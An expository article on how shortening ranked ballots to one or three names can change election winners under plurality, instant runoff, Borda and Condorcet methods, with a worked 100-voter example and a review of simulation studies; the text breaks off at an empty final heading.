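# Single-vote and top-three ballots compared with full rankings: how shortening the ballot changes the winner

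## Rankings, counting rules and shortened ballots

On a ranked ballot, a voter lists the candidates in order of preference. Voting theorists mostly work with ballots that rank every candidate, but the ballots used in practice are usually shorter. A single-vote ballot records only the first choice. Cities that hold ranked elections also often limit how many candidates a voter can rank. Dickerson, Martin and McCune point out in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* that Minneapolis lets voters rank up to three candidates and New York City up to five, however many run.

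Two elections with the same candidates and the same voters, holding the same preferences, can have different winners if one ballot has room for only three names and the other has room for all of them. Whether they do depends on how voters rank their lower choices and on the counting rule, since some rules use every place on the ballot and others make little use of any place below the first. The effect is easiest to see in an election with exactly one winner, such as a mayoral election.

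### What a ballot records

Let m be the number of candidates and n the number of voters. A full ranking orders all m candidates from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* sets three conditions for it: of any two different candidates, one ranks above the other; a voter who ranks X above Y and Y above Z also ranks X above Z; and no candidate ranks above itself. These conditions rule out ties and circles within one voter's ranking, although circles do occur in the preferences of the electorate as a whole. The collection of all voters' rankings is the profile. Ordinary counting rules ignore who cast which ballot, so a profile can be written as a short table showing how many voters gave each ranking.

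A top-k ballot keeps only the first k places of a voter's ranking, so a single vote has k = 1 and a top-three ballot has k = 3. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) defines ballots of every length by splitting the candidates into a top part and a truncated part. The voter ranks the top part strictly, prefers everyone in it to everyone in the truncated part, and is indifferent among the truncated candidates. In a full ranking, the truncated part is empty.

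A voter who stops ranking with places still left on the ballot can reasonably be described as indifferent among the remaining alternatives. That description fits poorly when the ballot has no places left, because the voter may have a firm view about who should come fourth and who should come last. *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026) models voters' opinions separately from their ballots. Every voter has a complete ranking of the alternatives and a threshold below which alternatives are unacceptable, but the ballot may rank only some of the alternatives.

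Researchers distinguish forced truncation, where the ballot limits how many candidates anyone may rank, from voluntary truncation, where a voter ranks fewer candidates than the ballot allows. Both can occur in the same election. On a three-place ballot with ten candidates, a voter who marks only one name has truncated voluntarily, and the limit makes no difference to that ballot. Another voter who would have ranked seven candidates loses four rankings to the limit. Both ballots leave candidates unranked, and the count generally treats them alike. Dickerson and colleagues treat unranked candidates as tied for last place, and observe that election offices running ranked elections do the same without describing it that way.

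### Four ways to compare the candidates

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first choices. Lower choices don't count, so a single-vote ballot contains all the information needed to find the winner.

Instant runoff uses more of the ranking, but only as needed. Each ballot first counts for its first choice. The candidate with the fewest ballots is eliminated, and those ballots pass to their next remaining choice. This repeats until one candidate is left. Stopping once a candidate holds a majority of the ballots still in play gives the same winner. Other names for the method include ranked-choice voting, preferential voting, the alternative vote and the Hare rule.

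A ballot is exhausted, and no longer counts, once every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated. This can happen to a shortened ballot but not to a full ranking, which includes every remaining candidate. If each ballot ranks only one candidate, no votes ever transfer, so the candidate who led at the start wins. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022), in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, therefore treat plurality as instant runoff with a ballot length of one. Plurality and instant runoff with full rankings are then the two ends of a scale of ballot lengths, with top-three ballots in between.

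The count needs a rule for ties for last place. The rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy removes all the tied candidates together, while Tomlinson and colleagues allow any tie-break, including a coin flip. The choice of rule seldom matters in large elections.

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, turns places into points. A first place is worth m−1 points, a second place m−2, and so on down to 0 for last. The highest total wins. As a formula, with r for the place on the ballot:

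Borda score of X = sum over r = 1, …, m of (m − r) × (number of voters who rank X in place r).

A scoring rule gives each place on the ballot a fixed number of points and adds up each candidate's points. Plurality is the scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other place.

The remaining approach compares candidates two at a time, ignoring the others. The candidate whom more voters rank above the other wins the comparison. A candidate who wins every comparison is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and opponent in this argument. One who loses every comparison is the Condorcet loser. An election may have neither. If three voters rank ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

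Borda's and Condorcet's methods can both be described in terms of one-to-one contests between candidates. With m candidates, a candidate in place r on a ballot ranks above m−r others and receives m−r Borda points. A candidate's Borda score is therefore the total number of votes they receive across all their one-to-one contests, while Condorcet counted how many of those contests they win.

These rules can disagree even when every voter submits a full ranking. The encyclopedia's opening example has 21 voters: 3 with ABCD, 5 with ACBD, 7 with BDCA and 6 with CBDA. A wins on first choices, with 8, but is also the Condorcet loser. C is the Condorcet winner, but beats B by only 11 to 10. Borda elects B, with 44 points to C's 38. If an election changes its ballot and its counting rule together, it is therefore impossible to tell from a new winner alone which change was responsible. To isolate the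 effect of the ballot, it helps to start with voters whose full rankings give the same winner under each method.

### One hundred voters and five candidates

Here is such a profile, with n = 100 and m = 5.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 24 | B | C | D | E | A |
| 22 | C | B | D | E | A |
| 8 | D | B | C | E | A |
| 6 | D | C | B | E | A |
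| 6 | E | B | C | D | A |
| 7 | E | C | B | D | A |

In this electorate, 27 voters rank A first and the other 73 rank A last. The first choices of those 73 are split among four candidates, of whom B and C have the most supporters. Most voters in or near either of these two camps would accept the other camp's candidate. A's supporters don't much like B or C, but they prefer C.

An instant runoff on the full rankings goes as follows.

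| Count | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 27 | 24 | 22 | 14 | 13 |
| E out | 27 | 30 | 29 | 14 | – |
| D out | 27 | 38 | 35 | – | – |
| A out | – | 38 | 62 | – | – |

E is eliminated first, and E's 13 ballots split 6 to B and 7 to C. D is eliminated next, with 8 ballots going to B and 6 to C. A is then last with 27 ballots. All of them rank D second and E third, both already eliminated, so they transfer to their fourth choice, C. C beats B by 62 to 38, after trailing B at every earlier stage of the count.

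In the Borda count, first place is worth 4 points and each lower place one point less. C has 22 first places (88 points), 37 second places (111), 14 third places (28) and 27 fourth places (27), for a total of 254. The same calculation gives D 242, B 230, E 166 and A 108. C wins again, and D finishes second even though B beats D one to one, 59 to 41. D has more points than B because A's supporters put D second and B last, which gives D a three-point advantage on each of 27 ballots. One-to-one comparisons don't measure the size of that advantage.

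One to one, C beats everybody:

| Contest | Votes for C | Votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| C against B | 62 | 38 |
| C against E | 60 | 40 |
| C against D | 59 | 41 |
| C against A | 73 | 27 |

C is therefore the Condorcet winner. The four figures in the middle column necessarily add up to C's 254 Borda points. A loses to each of the other four by 73 to 27, so it is the Condorcet loser.

With full rankings, C wins by instant runoff, by points and by one-to-one comparison. But the same hundred voters, with the same opinions, elect A using single votes and B using top-three ballots.

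### How many different ballots a voter could cast

One way to measure what a shorter ballot gives up is to count the distinct ballots that a voter could hand in. There are m candidates for first place, m−1 remaining for second, and so on for k places. The product is

m × (m−1) × … × (m−k+1) = m! / (m−k)!,

where m! stands for m × (m−1) × … × 1. Williams, Baltz and Stewart (2024), in *Votes Can Be Confidently Bought in Some Ranked Ballot Elections*, use this formula for the strictest kind of ballot, on which voters must fill every place. (Their interest in it is practical. If far more orders are possible than there are voters, a vote buyer can assign somebody an unusual order and look for it in the published results.) For a small field and a large one it gives:

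| Candidates | Single vote | Top three | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 60 | 120 |
| 12 | 12 | 1,320 | 479,001,600 |

With five candidates, a top-three ballot comes close to a full ranking. It leaves out two candidates, who can be ordered in only two ways, so it is consistent with 2 of the 120 possible full rankings. A single vote is consistent with 24. With twelve candidates, a top-three ballot leaves out nine and is consistent with 362,880 full rankings, while a single vote is consistent with nearly 40 million. Although the ballot paper may look much the same, a top-three ballot leaves far more of the voter's ranking unknown with twelve candidates than with five.

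In the hundred-voter profile, a top-three ballot omits only the order of each voter's last two candidates, yet that omission changes the winner from C to B. The number of possible ballots measures how much voters can express, but it does not directly measure how often shortening the ballot changes the winner. That depends on whether the omitted preferences decide the contest. Shortening the ballot also limits every counting rule. If two electorates' rankings match in the first three places and differ below, their top-three ballots are identical. A rule that uses only those ballots and involves no lottery must pick the same winner for both, even where the full rankings would elect different people.

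Dropping only the last place from a full ranking loses no information, because a voter who has ranked four of five candidates has also settled who comes fifth. The formula therefore gives 120 for both k = 4 and k = 5. Tomlinson and colleagues and Dickerson and colleagues both note that, in an instant runoff with m candidates, ballots with m−1 places always produce the same winner as ballots with m places. In a five-candidate race, a three-place ballot is the longest one that loses information.

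Most real elections also let voters rank fewer candidates than the ballot allows, which increases the number of possible ballots. Williams and colleagues count them by summing the formula over every permitted length. A three-place ballot with five candidates can then be filled in 5 + 20 + 60 = 85 ways instead of 60, and one with twelve candidates in 12 + 132 + 1,320 = 1,464 ways instead of 1,320. The increase is modest because the longest ballots make up most of the total.

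Voters may use only a tiny fraction of the possible full rankings. PrefLib's *Irish Election Data* (2013), from a public library of preference data, includes the votes cast in Dublin North at the 2002 Irish general election, when 12 candidates stood. The constituency used the single transferable vote, the multi-winner form of instant runoff, and voters could rank as many candidates as they liked. The file holds 43,942 votes, many of them partial rankings. Even if every voter had submitted a different full ranking, they would have used fewer than one in ten thousand of the 479,001,600 possible. If the same voters were spread evenly over the 1,320 possible top-three ballots, about 33 would have cast each one.

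## How short ballots are simulated from full rankings

Researchers simulate shorter ballots by taking the most complete rankings they can get, deleting the lower places and counting again. They do this because elections don't collect ballots of two different lengths from the same voters and count both.

### Cutting and recounting

Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, used the procedure on several counting rules at once. It has four steps:

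1. Take a profile of full rankings and find the winner under the chosen rule.
2. Cut every ballot after its first k places.
3. Decide how to treat the candidates now missing from each ballot, and find the winner again.
4. Note whether the two winners match, then repeat for other values of k and for many other profiles.

The success rate for a rule and ballot length is the share of profiles in which the winners match. Ayadi and colleagues varied k from 1 to m−2, since m−1 places determine the full ranking, and drew 1,000 random profiles for each setting. With that sample, a true rate of 50% will usually be estimated at between 47% and 53%, so small gaps between two rules could be sampling error.

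Step 3 needs no decision in an instant runoff, where a ballot drops out once it has no candidates left. A points rule does need a decision, such as giving every unranked candidate zero or giving each of them the average of the points for the missing places, which for the Borda count is (m−k−1)/2. This average is also the expected score of an unranked candidate if the voter had filled in the rest at random. With twelve candidates and a top-three ballot, the ranked candidates get 11, 10 and 9 points either way, and the other nine get 0 or 4 each.

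The choice changes how much a first place counts relative to a third place. Subtracting 4 points from every candidate on every ballot doesn't change the order of the totals, so the averaging option is equivalent to a scale of 7, 6, 5 and 0. A first place is then worth 1.4 times a third place, compared with about 1.2 times on the scale of 11, 10, 9 and 0. Ayadi and colleagues got very similar results from both options and reported only the averaging version. For one-to-one comparisons, they in effect tie the unranked candidates for last place, so a ballot doesn't count for either side when two of its unranked candidates are compared.

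### Holding the voters still

Step 2 relies on the fixed-preference assumption that a voter given a short ballot reports exactly the top of the ranking they would give on a long one. This is the central assumption of the study by Tomlinson and colleagues. Because the voters and the voting rule stay the same, only the missing ranks can change the winner, so the procedure measures the mechanical effect of shortening the ballot.

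The simulation doesn't predict what would happen if a city changed its ballot. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a Minneapolis voter whose three favourites have no realistic chance, and who fills the three places with stronger candidates they like less. The researchers leave such reactions out because nobody can know how the same people would have voted without the limit. Tomlinson and colleagues call their results an approximation.

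It is unclear which way the omission biases the results. If many voters saved their last place for a front-runner, fewer ballots would run out, and the mechanical method would overstate the effect of the limit. But the same caution could also cause a candidate who would have won on sincere ballots to lose, and the method would miss that.

### Generated electorates

The simplest way to get full rankings is to generate them at random. Under impartial culture, each voter's ranking is drawn from all m! possible rankings with equal probability. Guilbaud used the model in 1952 to study how often majority preferences form a cycle. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, surveyed voting experiments at three computer science conferences and found impartial culture in 54.6% of the papers that used rankings, even though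 researchers commonly agree that it doesn't produce realistic elections. It has no parameters to set, so every experiment draws from the same distribution. Boehmer and colleagues accept it as a common basis for comparison and urge researchers to use other models as well.

Impartial culture is a severe test for short ballots because no candidate has a real advantage. With 1,000 voters and five candidates, each candidate can expect 200 first choices, and chance typically shifts that number by about 13 in either direction. Chance therefore decides the winner, usually by a small margin, and the chance variation in first places is only weakly related to the variation in lower places. Adding voters doesn't help much, because a larger electorate is still expected to divide evenly.

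The Mallows model adds a shared opinion. It starts from a central ranking σ and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

P(r) = φ^d(r, σ) / Z

Here d(r, σ) is the number of pairs of candidates that r and σ put in opposite orders, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For m candidates, Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)). The dispersion parameter φ runs from 0 to 1, and each additional reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by φ. At φ = 0 everybody votes the central ranking, and at φ = 1 the model turns into impartial culture. With three candidates, central ranking ABC and φ = 0.5, Z is 2.625 and the probabilities are:

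| Ranking | Pairs reversed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 38% |
| BAC, ACB | 1 | 19% each |
| BCA, CAB | 2 | 10% each |
| CBA | 3 | 5% |

A has 57% of the first choices here and beats both rivals one to one. For any φ below 1, the candidate at the top of the central ranking is expected to lead on first choices, on points and in every one-to-one contest. All the rules and ballot lengths therefore converge on that candidate as the electorate grows, which means the Mallows model itself almost guarantees that short ballots do well in large electorates. In the seven-candidate runs of Ayadi and colleagues at φ = 0.8, the single-vote winner matched the full Borda winner in 77% of profiles with 100 voters and 96% with 500, while under impartial culture the rate stayed between 40% and 45%.

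The effect of φ also depends on the number of candidates. At φ = 0.8, the average voter reverses about 41% of the pairs in the central ranking when there are five candidates, but only about 26% when there are twenty, so the same φ describes a much more united electorate in the larger field. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) calls this unnatural and generally recommends a normalized version, in which the researcher sets norm-φ between 0 and 1 and works out the φ at which the expected number of reversed pairs equals norm-φ × m(m−1)/4. With m candidates, m(m−1)/4 is half of all pairs, the average number reversed under impartial culture. Ayadi and colleagues used the classic φ for fields of 7, 10, 15 and 20 candidates, so their comparisons across field sizes mix the effect of more candidates with the effect of more agreement.

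Spatial models give voters and candidates positions, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to furthest. In one dimension, the positions lie on a line, which can represent a political spectrum. Suppose A, B and C are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on a line from 0 to 1, with the voters spread evenly along it. Everyone left of 0.35, the midpoint between A and B, ranks A first, and everyone right of 0.6, the midpoint between B and C, ranks C first. The first choices are 35% for A, 25% for B and 40% for C. Nobody ranks B last, because B is between the other two.

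Tomlinson and colleagues computed vote shares in this way for up to 40 candidates, using the lengths of the intervals instead of sampling voters. Rankings change only at the midpoint between two candidates, so with m candidates at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 different rankings can occur. Five candidates allow at most 11 of the 120 possible rankings, and twelve allow at most 67 of 479,001,600.

Simulations of ballot length have relied on impartial culture and the one-dimensional line, and neither looks much like real voting. Faliszewski and colleagues developed a distance that compares elections by the diversity, agreement and polarization of their votes. It works for elections of different sizes and with truncated ballots, so they could place raw elections from the PrefLib library among generated ones. Most of the real elections fell among those generated by three kinds of model: spatial models with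 two to ten dimensions, Mallows models with norm-φ between 0.2 and 0.7, and urn models, in which drawing a ranking makes it more likely to be drawn again.

Truncation seems not to have distorted that picture badly. When Faliszewski and colleagues cut generated 16-candidate rankings to half their length, most kinds of election moved by less than 5% of the largest distance in their data, though elections under impartial culture moved by up to 15%. Some real elections also fell in areas where none of the models had produced any elections, so even a well-chosen model doesn't cover all real voting.

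### Real ballots and resampling

The alternative is to start from ballots that people cast. Tomlinson and colleagues took 168 elections from PrefLib, with 3 to 29 candidates. These included 87 from anonymous organizations, 21 Glasgow council elections, 14 San Francisco elections and 12 presidential elections of the American Psychological Association. Dickerson and colleagues built a larger collection of 1,171 elections. It has 1,066 Scottish council elections, 82 American political elections and 23 from the American Psychological Association, so its overall percentages mainly reflect the Scottish elections.

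A real election happens only once, and a single result can't show how close it came to a different outcome. Researchers can address this by resampling the ballots. They draw a ballot at random, copy it, put it back, and repeat until the new electorate is large enough. Some ballots appear several times and others not at all. The researchers then shorten the ballots in the new set and count them as they would any others.

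The number of ballots drawn strongly affects the results. Tomlinson and colleagues drew as many ballots as the original election had, and repeated this 10,000 times. Dickerson and colleagues drew at most 1,001 ballots, 1,000 times per election, partly to save computing time and partly to find the worst case. In the 2014 council election for District 8 in Berkeley, California, Lori Droste won at every ballot length, by 2,072 votes to 2,056 in the last round. Of the 1,000 small resamples, 614 had the same winner at every ballot length, 383 had two different winners and 3 had three. In resamples of the original size, only two candidates ever won. The election had about 4,500 ballots, so drawing 1,001 roughly doubles the random variation in each candidate's share compared with a full-size draw.

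Resampling can also favour somebody other than the actual winner. Tomlinson and colleagues give a general example that works with these numbers:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A | – |
| 1,002 | B | A |
| 1,001 | C | A |

A is eliminated first, and B beats C by one vote. In a resample, each of the three is about equally likely to come last. Whenever B or C comes last, that candidate's ballots transfer to A, who wins, so A wins about two resamples in three. Resampling measures how fragile a result is, but it can't supply rankings that no voter cast.

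Ayadi and colleagues used a variant of the method, drawing electorates of 10 to 2,000 voters from 3,662 of the nearly 44,000 ballots in the Dublin North file. These were probably the ballots that ranked all twelve candidates, since the method needs full rankings. Voters who rank every candidate may not be typical.

### Which elections to count

With real data, the choice of elections can affect the result as much as the choice of rule. In 31 of the 168 PrefLib elections, including all 14 from San Francisco, voters could rank only three candidates. For these elections, Tomlinson and colleagues could compare one- and two-place ballots with three-place ballots, but not three-place ballots with full rankings, so they could not tell whether the three-place limit itself had changed the winner. Dickerson and colleagues therefore kept only elections in which voters could rank every candidate.

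They also dropped every election in which a candidate won a majority of first choices, because that candidate wins an instant runoff at any ballot length. Dropping these elections raises the share of changed winners, and that share then describes only elections that went to a second round. The share across all elections can also be useful. The filter suits instant runoff and one-to-one comparisons better than it suits the Borda count, which a candidate with a majority of first choices can still lose.

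Elections with few candidates also dilute the figures. A top-three ballot loses information only when at least five candidates run, which leaves 1,073 of the 1,171 elections for testing it. Only 213 are left for testing a seven-place ballot. Success rates for different ballot lengths therefore come from different sets of elections, which could explain part of any trend.

The hardest compromise is that 1,039 of the 1,171 elections filled several seats, and Dickerson and colleagues counted them as if there were one. Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Practice*, give a typical example, a Midlothian ward that elected three councillors in 2012. Seven candidates stood, including two from Labour, with 1,574 and 525 first choices, and two from the Scottish National Party, with 1,257 and 358. For a single seat, each party would probably have put up one candidate,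 so a one-seat count of these ballots depends partly on transfers between running mates that a real one-seat race wouldn't have. Dickerson and colleagues found that multi-seat elections tend to be very close when counted for one seat, and suggest treating the results as something like an upper bound.

Ties between candidates are a problem mainly in small electorates. Ayadi and colleagues ran some experiments with 15 voters and seven candidates, where single votes will often leave two candidates tied. If separate coin tosses break ties in the short and full counts, the winners can differ by chance alone. Using the same order of priority to break ties in both counts prevents this. Ties can also occur within a ballot. Tomlinson and colleagues left out the 0.5% of ballots that ranked several candidates equally, while Dickerson and colleagues tried to follow each election office's practice.

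### Filling in ballots that stop early

Most voters don't rank every candidate even when they can. McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, studied 1,070 Scottish elections with about 5.5 million ballots. Only 13.2% of the ballots ranked all the candidates or all but one, and 58.0% ranked fewer candidates than there were seats. Nearly all these wards elected three or four councillors, so a three-place limit would leave at least that 58% unchanged. The "full-ranking winner" in such data is therefore the winner on ballots of whatever length voters chose. McCune and Naber point out that the ballots can't show why voters stopped ranking. The benchmark is fair if they were indifferent among the remaining candidates, but poor if they found ranking tiresome.

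One way to complete short ballots is to extend them in the same proportions as longer ballots that begin with the same ranking. In the worked example of Bardal and colleagues, ten ballots rank only ABC, while 38 longer ballots begin with ABC and continue with D (9 ballots), E (12) or F (17). Dividing the ten short ballots in the same proportions gives 2.37 for D, 3.16 for E and 4.47 for F. Rounding down leaves one ballot unassigned, which goes to F because it has the largest remainder. D therefore gets 2 ballots, E gets 3 and F gets 5.

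The process repeats one place at a time. It stops when there are fewer than 10% as many ballots of the next length as of the current length, because too few voters are then left to copy. Bardal and colleagues filled any places still empty at random.

They then reran their comparison of multi-seat rules on the completed ballots and found very similar results. They were mainly interested in a test of proportionality, which requires a large enough group of voters who all rank the same candidates above everyone else to get a matching share of the seats. Every possible result passed the test in 27.5% of elections with the original ballots and in 21.8% with the completed ones. In one Glasgow ward with three seats, completion raised the share of voters who ranked both Labour candidates on top from about 31% to 32.4%, still short of the third they needed. Bardal and colleagues concluded that truncation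 had a rather limited effect.

Completing the ballots had a larger effect on the comparison between single votes and rankings, though. They also counted the elections by a multi-seat version of the single vote, which gives the seats to the candidates with the most first choices. Its results differed from the Scottish ranked count in 277 of the 1,070 elections on the original ballots and in 376 on the completed ones. Completion never alters a first choice, so the whole increase comes from changes in the ranked count's results. Some of the increase may be noise from the random filling, but it suggests that incomplete ballots understate the difference that full rankings would make.

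McCune and Naber used almost the same method, but left a ballot incomplete if no other ballot began with the same ranking and listed more candidates. Completing the ballots changed the set of winners in 130 elections (12%), by one seat each. They also tried a deliberately extreme version, which added the strongest losing candidate in the next free place on every ballot that had left that candidate out, and this changed the winners in 745 elections (69.6%). The two results differ only because the researchers made different assumptions about how voters would have ranked the candidates they left out.

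Copying from longer ballots assumes that voters who stop after ABC would have continued like those who did continue. If the voters who stop differ systematically, the method misses the difference. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) tests other probability models for completing exhausted ballots and finds that whether completion changes the outcome depends mainly on how close the election was and how unevenly exhaustion was spread among the candidates' supporters.

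Generated rankings are complete, unlike many real ballots, so researchers shorten them artificially. Tomlinson and colleagues repeated their simulations after cutting each ballot to a random length between 1 and m, and got much the same pattern. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) shortens ballots to roughly match the share of voters who mark only one candidate in competitive American ranked elections, a median of about 35% with three candidates. In one version of its simulations, ideology determines who stops early, while in another it is random. Nobody yet knows which version is more realistic, because there has been little thorough study of why real voters cast short ballots.

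## What a single vote does to the winner

When every ballot has only one name, instant runoff, the Borda count and the usual head-to-head methods all elect the same candidate, the one with the most first choices.

If each voter in the hundred-voter profile names only one candidate, an instant runoff eliminates E, D, C and B in turn. Their ballots list no other candidate to transfer to, so A wins with the 27 votes it had at the start. Tomlinson and colleagues remark that, in this sense, every plurality vote for a loser is an exhausted ballot.

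For the Borda count, let f be a candidate's number of first choices. If unranked candidates get nothing, the candidate's score is (m−1) × f. If they get the average of the missing places, it is

n(m−2)/2 + f × m/2.

The first term is the same for every candidate and the second grows with f, so either way the candidates finish in order of first-choice votes. With averaging, A gets 217.5 points, B 210 and C 205.

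In a one-to-one contest between A and B, a ballot that names only D counts for neither side. Only their own first choices are left to compare, and A beats B by 27 to 24. A also beats C by 27 to 22, D by 27 to 14 and E by 27 to 13. On the full rankings A loses every one of these contests by 73 to 27, so shortening the ballots turns the Condorcet loser into an apparent Condorcet winner. (A stricter rule, under which a contest needs the support of more than half of all voters, would find no winner here.)

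Shortening the ballot also lowers the Borda totals of candidates whom voters rank between first and last. If unranked candidates get zero points, C drops from 254 points on the full ballots to 88 on the short ones. A scores 108 on both, because every voter ranks A first or last.

### Vote splitting

A wins because the 73 voters who rank A last divide their first choices among four other candidates, an effect called vote splitting. All 73 prefer any of those four to A, but a single-vote ballot doesn't let them record that preference.

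If any one of the four had stayed out of the race, A would have lost even with single votes. The table gives the first choices after one candidate withdraws.

| Withdraws | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 27 | 24 | 22 | 14 | 13 | A |
| B | 27 | – | 46 | 14 | 13 | C |
| C | 27 | 46 | – | 14 | 13 | B |
| D | 27 | 32 | 28 | – | 13 | B |
| E | 27 | 30 | 29 | 14 | – | B |

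*A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) defines a spoiler as a losing candidate whose removal changes the winner. By that definition, all four losers here are spoilers, including E, who has the fewest votes. C, the winner on full rankings, wins the single vote only if B withdraws.

A single-vote ballot can elect the Condorcet loser, the candidate who would lose to every rival one-to-one, whenever the leader has less than half the first choices. Suppose the leader has f of n votes. The other n − f voters could all rank the leader last without their single votes showing it. If they did, and f is below n/2, every rival would beat the leader by n − f to f. A leader with more than n/2 votes beats every rival, however the other voters rank the candidates. With five candidates, a leader can win with just over 20% of the vote, and the other voters, almost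 80%, might all rank that candidate last.

If every voter outside A's camp ranked A second, A would beat B by 76 to 24 and the other candidates by more, and would be the Condorcet winner. The single votes would still be 27, 24, 22, 14 and 13. When no candidate has a majority, a single-vote count therefore can't show whether the leader is the Condorcet winner or the candidate most voters rank last.

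### How far the points can move the result

Plurality is one of the scoring rules, also called positional rules. Any schedule of points will do as long as a lower place never earns more than a higher one. Four such schedules elect four different people from the full rankings of the hundred voters:

| Points for each place | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 27 | 24 | 22 | 14 | 13 | A |
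| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 27 | 60 | 59 | 41 | 13 | B |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 27 | 73 | 73 | 87 | 40 | D |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 108 | 230 | 254 | 242 | 166 | C |

E can't win under any schedule, because at least as many voters put D in their top one as put E there, and the same is true of the top two, top three and top four. In some other profiles, every candidate can win under some schedule. For any number of candidates above two, there is a profile in which each number of equally weighted places, from one up to one fewer than the number of candidates, produces a different winner, and the remaining candidate wins the Borda count.

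Saari's *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile* develops a geometric theory of which results a fixed profile can produce as the points change. Every points schedule is a weighted sum of simple ones that give 1 point to each of the top one, top two, top three and so on. Borda's 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 is the sum of four of these, and plurality puts all the weight on the first. As the weights shift, the candidates' totals change smoothly and overtake one another. With m candidates, one profile can yield up to m! − (m−1)! different orders of finish without ties, which is four of the six possible orders for three candidates and more than three million for ten.

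A related theorem of Saari's compares results as candidates enter and leave. Five candidates form 26 groups of two or more. *Voting paradoxes*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, states that for almost every choice of points, some set of voters with ordinary rankings can produce any combination of orders of finish for these groups, however inconsistent. The Borda count allows the fewest such paradoxes.

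The Borda count rules out a victory like A's because it can't elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every one-to-one contest. With n voters and m candidates, a Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m−1 contests. Its Borda score is the sum of these votes, so it is less than n(m−1)/2. That is the average score of all the candidates, and a candidate below the average can't have the highest score.

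### How often the single vote elects the Condorcet winner

Saari's theorems show what can happen, and some of the profiles behind them are very contrived. To learn what is likely, researchers measure a rule's Condorcet efficiency, which is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule elects that candidate.

Plurality's efficiency with three candidates has been calculated exactly under the impartial anonymous culture, a model that treats every possible table of vote counts as equally likely. *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (2011) gives the figure for large electorates as 119/135, or 88.1%. Another model, impartial culture, produces closer elections and lower figures.

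The best-known simulations are in Merrill's (1984) *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, which found that the Borda count did well and plurality did badly. In the impartial-culture runs with 25 voters, plurality elected the Condorcet winner 79% of the time with three candidates, 62% with five and 43% with ten. Borda's rate fell only from 91% with three candidates to 84% with ten. Each extra candidate can split first choices further, while a full ranking still records how a voter compares every pair.

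Merrill also modeled voters and candidates as holding positions on two or four issues. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting*, a page that argues for electoral reform, reproduces Merrill's later results for five candidates and 1,000 voters. The ranges below cover two and four issues, with and without correlation between them.

| Electorate | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
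| Impartial culture | 60% | 88% | 85% |
| Candidates as spread out as voters | 57–81% | 78–97% | 86–92% |
| Candidates half as spread out as voters | 21–42% | 34–72% | 84–94% |

Choosing among five candidates at random would pick the Condorcet winner 20% of the time, so at its worst the single vote did barely better than chance. The bottom row is what one would expect if candidates move toward the middle of the electorate, because several of them then split the voters there, while the candidate furthest out has no rival for the voters on that side. Accurate Democracy also reports simulations by Chamberlin and Cohen in which plurality, with four tightly bunched candidates, elected the one furthest from the centre 38% of the time and the nearest 23% of the time.

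Polarization can have a similar effect. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) simulated 100,000 three-candidate elections for each model, including models with voters in two opposed camps. Usually two candidates stood in one camp and one in the other, and the lone candidate led on first choices. Plurality was much more likely than instant runoff to elect the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters. It did less badly at avoiding the candidate with the lowest Borda score, because a large block of first places earns many points. A, who leads on first choices but comes last on points, is therefore a more extreme case than the typical plurality winner in these simulations.

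Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) tested 54 voting rules on elections built from two sets of survey data as well as on theoretical models, so their results don't rest only on artificial electorates. They scored each rule by how much total satisfaction its winners gave voters. Most rules scored nearly the same, but plurality was among the few that did poorly.

Results vary more widely with recorded preferences. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports an efficiency of 88% for plurality across its whole collection, the same as for Borda and six percentage points below instant runoff. The collection includes Formula 1 seasons and city rankings, which are elections only in a loose sense. On the city rankings, plurality's efficiency falls to 46%.

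Hansen, in *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, built 61,566 seven-candidate elections from Yahoo users' ratings of musical artists, each with at least 60,000 raters. Borda elected the Condorcet winner in 81.5% of them and plurality in 60.6%, though I would not rely heavily on the plurality figure.

Users gave many artists identical ratings, and Hansen broke those ties at random, so many of the "first choices" were rated no higher than the artists ranked just below them. The artists also all came from the 500 most rated, so the same artists and raters recur throughout, and the elections are far from independent tests.

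### When one name is enough

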